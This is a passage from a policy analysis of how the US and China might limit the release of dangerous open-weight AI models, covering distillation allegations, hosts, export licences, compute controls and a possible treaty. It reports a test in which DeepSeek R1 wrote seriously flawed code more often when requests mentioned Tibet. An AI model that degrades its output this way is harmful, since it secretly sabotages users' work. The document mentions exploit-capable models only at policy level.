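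The alleged distillation of Fable 5 could account for only part of K3's training, because Moonshot had about 18 days of public access to Fable before it launched K3. Fable was public for three days in June and again from 1 July, and K3 went online on 16 July. Eighteen days could be long enough to collect answers and use them in the last stage of training, where a developer teaches a model to write code or work as an agent, but it isn't long enough to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. Moonshot could have distilled earlier American models for longer, but that would be a different allegation.

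Watermarks would be better evidence than a model calling itself ChatGPT, if they are patterns that a developer deliberately hid in its model's answers. Outsiders would need to know how often the patterns appear and in which systems. A faint trace could come from text Moonshot found online, but a strong one would be hard to explain innocently.

The chip and distillation allegations also call for different remedies. If Moonshot rented restricted chips, the November rule addresses the problem. If it distilled Fable, the remedy is better account security at Anthropic, perhaps with penalties for Moonshot. Either remedy might weaken or delay the next model, but K3 would remain available.

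In late July the US government seemed about to act against the developers themselves. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the government would almost certainly put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Axios that American companies should be free to use Chinese models. The public measures that followed were slower and mostly indirect. In September the National Security Agency and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and the rule on rented compute came in November.

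An Entity List entry may do little to stop a company from releasing a model. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was already on the list when it published its newest model, though the listing may have slowed the company down. According to the House committees, government testers consider the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far. The committees also say an American developer found in September that the model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

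### Repositories and hosts

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove a dangerous model. Removal would inconvenience casual users and reduce the number of modified versions in circulation, since people share most of those on the site. Anyone determined to have the weights could still get them from a Chinese repository or a file-sharing network. Hugging Face would also have to compare weights to find renamed copies.

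Removal works best in the first hours, before many people have copies. If a repository held very capable models for a few days before making them public, testers could examine them first. Chinese developers could avoid the delay by using a Chinese repository, but they would lose some of the attention that Hugging Face brings.

Hosts are a better target for enforcement, since most people who use a model as large as K3 rent access to it from them. A host with American operations has to obey American law wherever the model comes from. Truth on the Market opposes export controls but argues that the companies providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse and security threats. Rules for hosts are therefore one of the few measures that some opponents of restrictions might accept.

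Such rules would not cover hosts abroad, or anyone who can rent 64 accelerators and install the model privately. They would therefore do more to stop a teenager with a credit card than a foreign intelligence service. An organised criminal group could probably get around them, but it would have to spend money and leave a record with whoever rented it the machines.

The government currently makes little use of this point. Since the August framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, American companies can adopt a Chinese one that hasn't passed a federal test. A law could require American hosts to wait for CAISI's test results before offering any model above a set level of capability. The law would treat Chinese and American developers alike, and it wouldn't need Moonshot's cooperation, since testers could use the published weights.

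### Business customers

Several of the House committees' 12 recommendations would restrict customers. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them.

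Customers can drop Chinese models before any law requires it. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, also develops the competing Grok models, so Cursor has a commercial reason to switch as well. In The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, lawyers warn that an American company subject to export rules can break them by how it works with a Chinese model. Companies with cautious lawyers may stop using Chinese models for that reason alone.

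But these measures protect customers from a model that might harm them, which is not the danger that motivates limits on release. For example, the Manhattan Institute cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when the request mentioned topics such as Tibet. The institute knows of no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model. Uren finds the committees "a bit handwavy" about the risks to companies, and notes that DoorDash already treats a model's outputs as untrusted and checks the files it downloads.

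Federal procurement rules won't deter someone who wants to use a model for an attack. The committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models at Airbnb would not have prevented these breaches.

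### Offering an American alternative

Many American politicians would rather compete with Chinese models than ban them, because companies choose those models for being cheap and adaptable. The House committees propose a national open-weight initiative that would give American developers public compute, shared testing facilities and lawful access to frontier models for training. Federal agencies would buy the results. Uren supports this, but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to resist letting other companies legally distil their models.

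The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which was advancing in Congress in September, is a more modest attempt. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill, it would have to be reintroduced in January.

An article in Just Security gives the reasoning behind such plans. Chinese companies have kept releasing better models despite American controls, and the spread of those models is much harder to contain than shipments of goods. If the United States restricted its own open developers, users would have even more reason to choose Chinese models.

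A good American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but it wouldn't enforce a limit on release. To win customers back, the American models would have to be about as capable as the Chinese ones, and anyone could download them too. If Kimi K3 is too dangerous to publish, an American equivalent is too. The initiative makes sense for models that pass a test for dangerous capabilities, which would probably meet most of Airbnb's or DoorDash's needs.

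### China's own controls

The Chinese government is the only one that can directly stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing a model, and so far it has encouraged them to publish. The House committees note that the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that Chinese officials see general-purpose AI largely as a way to meet development goals such as manufacturing productivity, with models adapted to particular industries. Open weights suit those goals because a factory can retrain a model for its own machines.

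K3 also worried officials in Beijing. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of model weights abroad. At about the same time, Xi Jinping reaffirmed support for open source in a speech at the World AI Conference.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would prohibit exports of core technology from models trained on the most sensitive national data, and exports of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Other advanced models would need an export licence.

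Reports differ on which models China's proposed export licence would cover. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it would cover models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Important data means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, treats the size thresholds as separate from the important-data test and adds a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. K3's size alone would bring it under the licence on Shivam's reading, but on The Straits Times' reading a developer might avoid the licence by choosing its training data carefully.

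The draft doesn't cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and officials promise simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. It also exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. China would therefore keep selling hosted access but reserve the power to withhold the weights. This is nearly the reverse of the American directive against Fable 5, which restricted a hosted service.

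How much this changes depends on whether the ministry can refuse an "automatic" licence. If it can't, Moonshot can publish K3's successor after filling in a form. If it can, China will have a licensing requirement for open release before the United States does. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke takes the second possibility seriously, arguing that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off its models, though it isn't doing so now.

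Since 16 October, developers have had to register planned exports of the listed technologies, even though the consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier case of registration starting with a draft, and suggests officials want better information before deciding what to restrict. One trigger for registration is licensing Chinese technology to someone abroad. This could include open-weight licences, but officials haven't settled what counts as exporting a model. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that registration also covers exports already under way.

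A model leaves the top ten once enough better ones exist, so a licence requirement based on rank alone would only delay its release, which is a useful side effect. The size threshold doesn't expire, and it may soon cover many models, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

Foreign governments shouldn't rely on these rules to protect them. Chinese officials might refuse a licence because a model could help terrorists, but they might also do so to gain leverage in a trade dispute. They could also allow the release of a dangerous model if they thought it would harm the United States more than China. Still, the rules show that China, the world's main source of open models, could stop their release without any action by Washington.

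### How long control of compute can replace control of release

If a government can't stop a foreign developer from publishing, it can try to keep the developer from training the model in the first place. How much time this gains depends on how quickly training gets cheaper. Suppose a dangerous model takes N chips to train today, a developer can get only A chips, and the number required falls by a factor of g each year. The developer then has to wait

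t = ln(N / A) / ln(g) years.

This example sets N at 32,000, the number of H100s that could complete 10²⁶ operations in three months, and assumes the developer can get 5,000. The 5,000 and the remaining values are invented.

| Chips the developer can get | Wait if the requirement falls threefold a year | Wait if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 500 | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |

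Cutting the developer's chip supply by 90% would be a major achievement for a customs service, but it would add only about two years to the wait in the first case and one in the second. A patient developer could shorten the wait by running fewer chips for longer. However, some of the fall in training costs may come from distillation. If American developers got better at preventing it, training costs in China would fall more slowly and each smuggled chip would matter less.

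The controls seem to have gained less time than the longer figures in the table suggest. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months, and not all of that gap is due to chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but points out that they didn't stop DeepSeek, because developers can also improve models through better algorithms and designs.

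Chip shortages may encourage open release. A company that can't serve all its customers, like Moonshot after K3's launch, loses less by publishing the weights and still gains users and reputation. If Chinese developers had as many chips as OpenAI, more of them might keep their best models closed. But if the United States sold them the chips, the result could be a stronger closed model under an authoritarian government, which is what Amodei fears most.

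Control over running a published model probably won't last as long as control over training. Epoch AI's findings suggest that a dangerous ability may fit on a consumer graphics card after only about a year, and people could then use it without a host or cloud company. Control of compute can therefore delay a dangerous open model and, for perhaps a year, limit who uses one, but it can't replace a decision by the developer's own government about whether to allow its release.

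### A narrow agreement with China

The American and Chinese governments might agree that neither should let its companies publish a model that would help a small group kill very large numbers of people, even though they are unlikely to agree on who should lead in AI or how many chips China may buy. China's commerce ministry justified its October draft by citing the risk that non-state actors could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. American advocates of restriction also fear such attacks.

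The United States and China have some diplomacy to build on. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* reports that they have committed to keep humans in command of nuclear weapons, and that in September they launched a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI.

An agreement could start with the limit proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, which would keep the weights of expert-level virology models private. Each government would test its own companies' models with the safeguards removed and block the publication of any that performed at expert level in virology. Both countries could still build such models and use them at home.

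The main advantage of an agreement to limit release is that violations would be visible. A treaty against secretly training a model needs inspectors in data centres, but a published model is public. If a Chinese company released a forbidden model, American testers could download it and check it within days. By then it would be too late to undo the release, so the agreement would have to rely on each government's wish to avoid the danger as well as its fear of retaliation.

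The most serious objection is that the bargain would be uneven, because American companies already keep their best models closed while Chinese companies depend on open release to win users abroad. A narrow limit reduces this problem because Chinese companies could still release most of their models, including those for coding and customer service. China might still ask for something in return, such as fewer restrictions on chips, and American politicians would find that hard to accept.

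The governments would also need a common test that didn't teach either of them, or anyone else, how to make a pathogen. They could agree on what level of help is unacceptable and keep the questions secret, though each would then have to trust the other's testers until a model was published. Hacking would be harder to include, since both countries' intelligence services use the same skills and wouldn't want to define them too precisely. The agreement would eventually have to include other countries, whose developers could also publish models, but for now few companies outside the United States and China can train a model at the frontier.

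To keep such an agreement, each government must be able to stop its own companies from publishing model weights. China is drafting a licence that could do this, while the United States would need to pass a law like the bills now before Congress.
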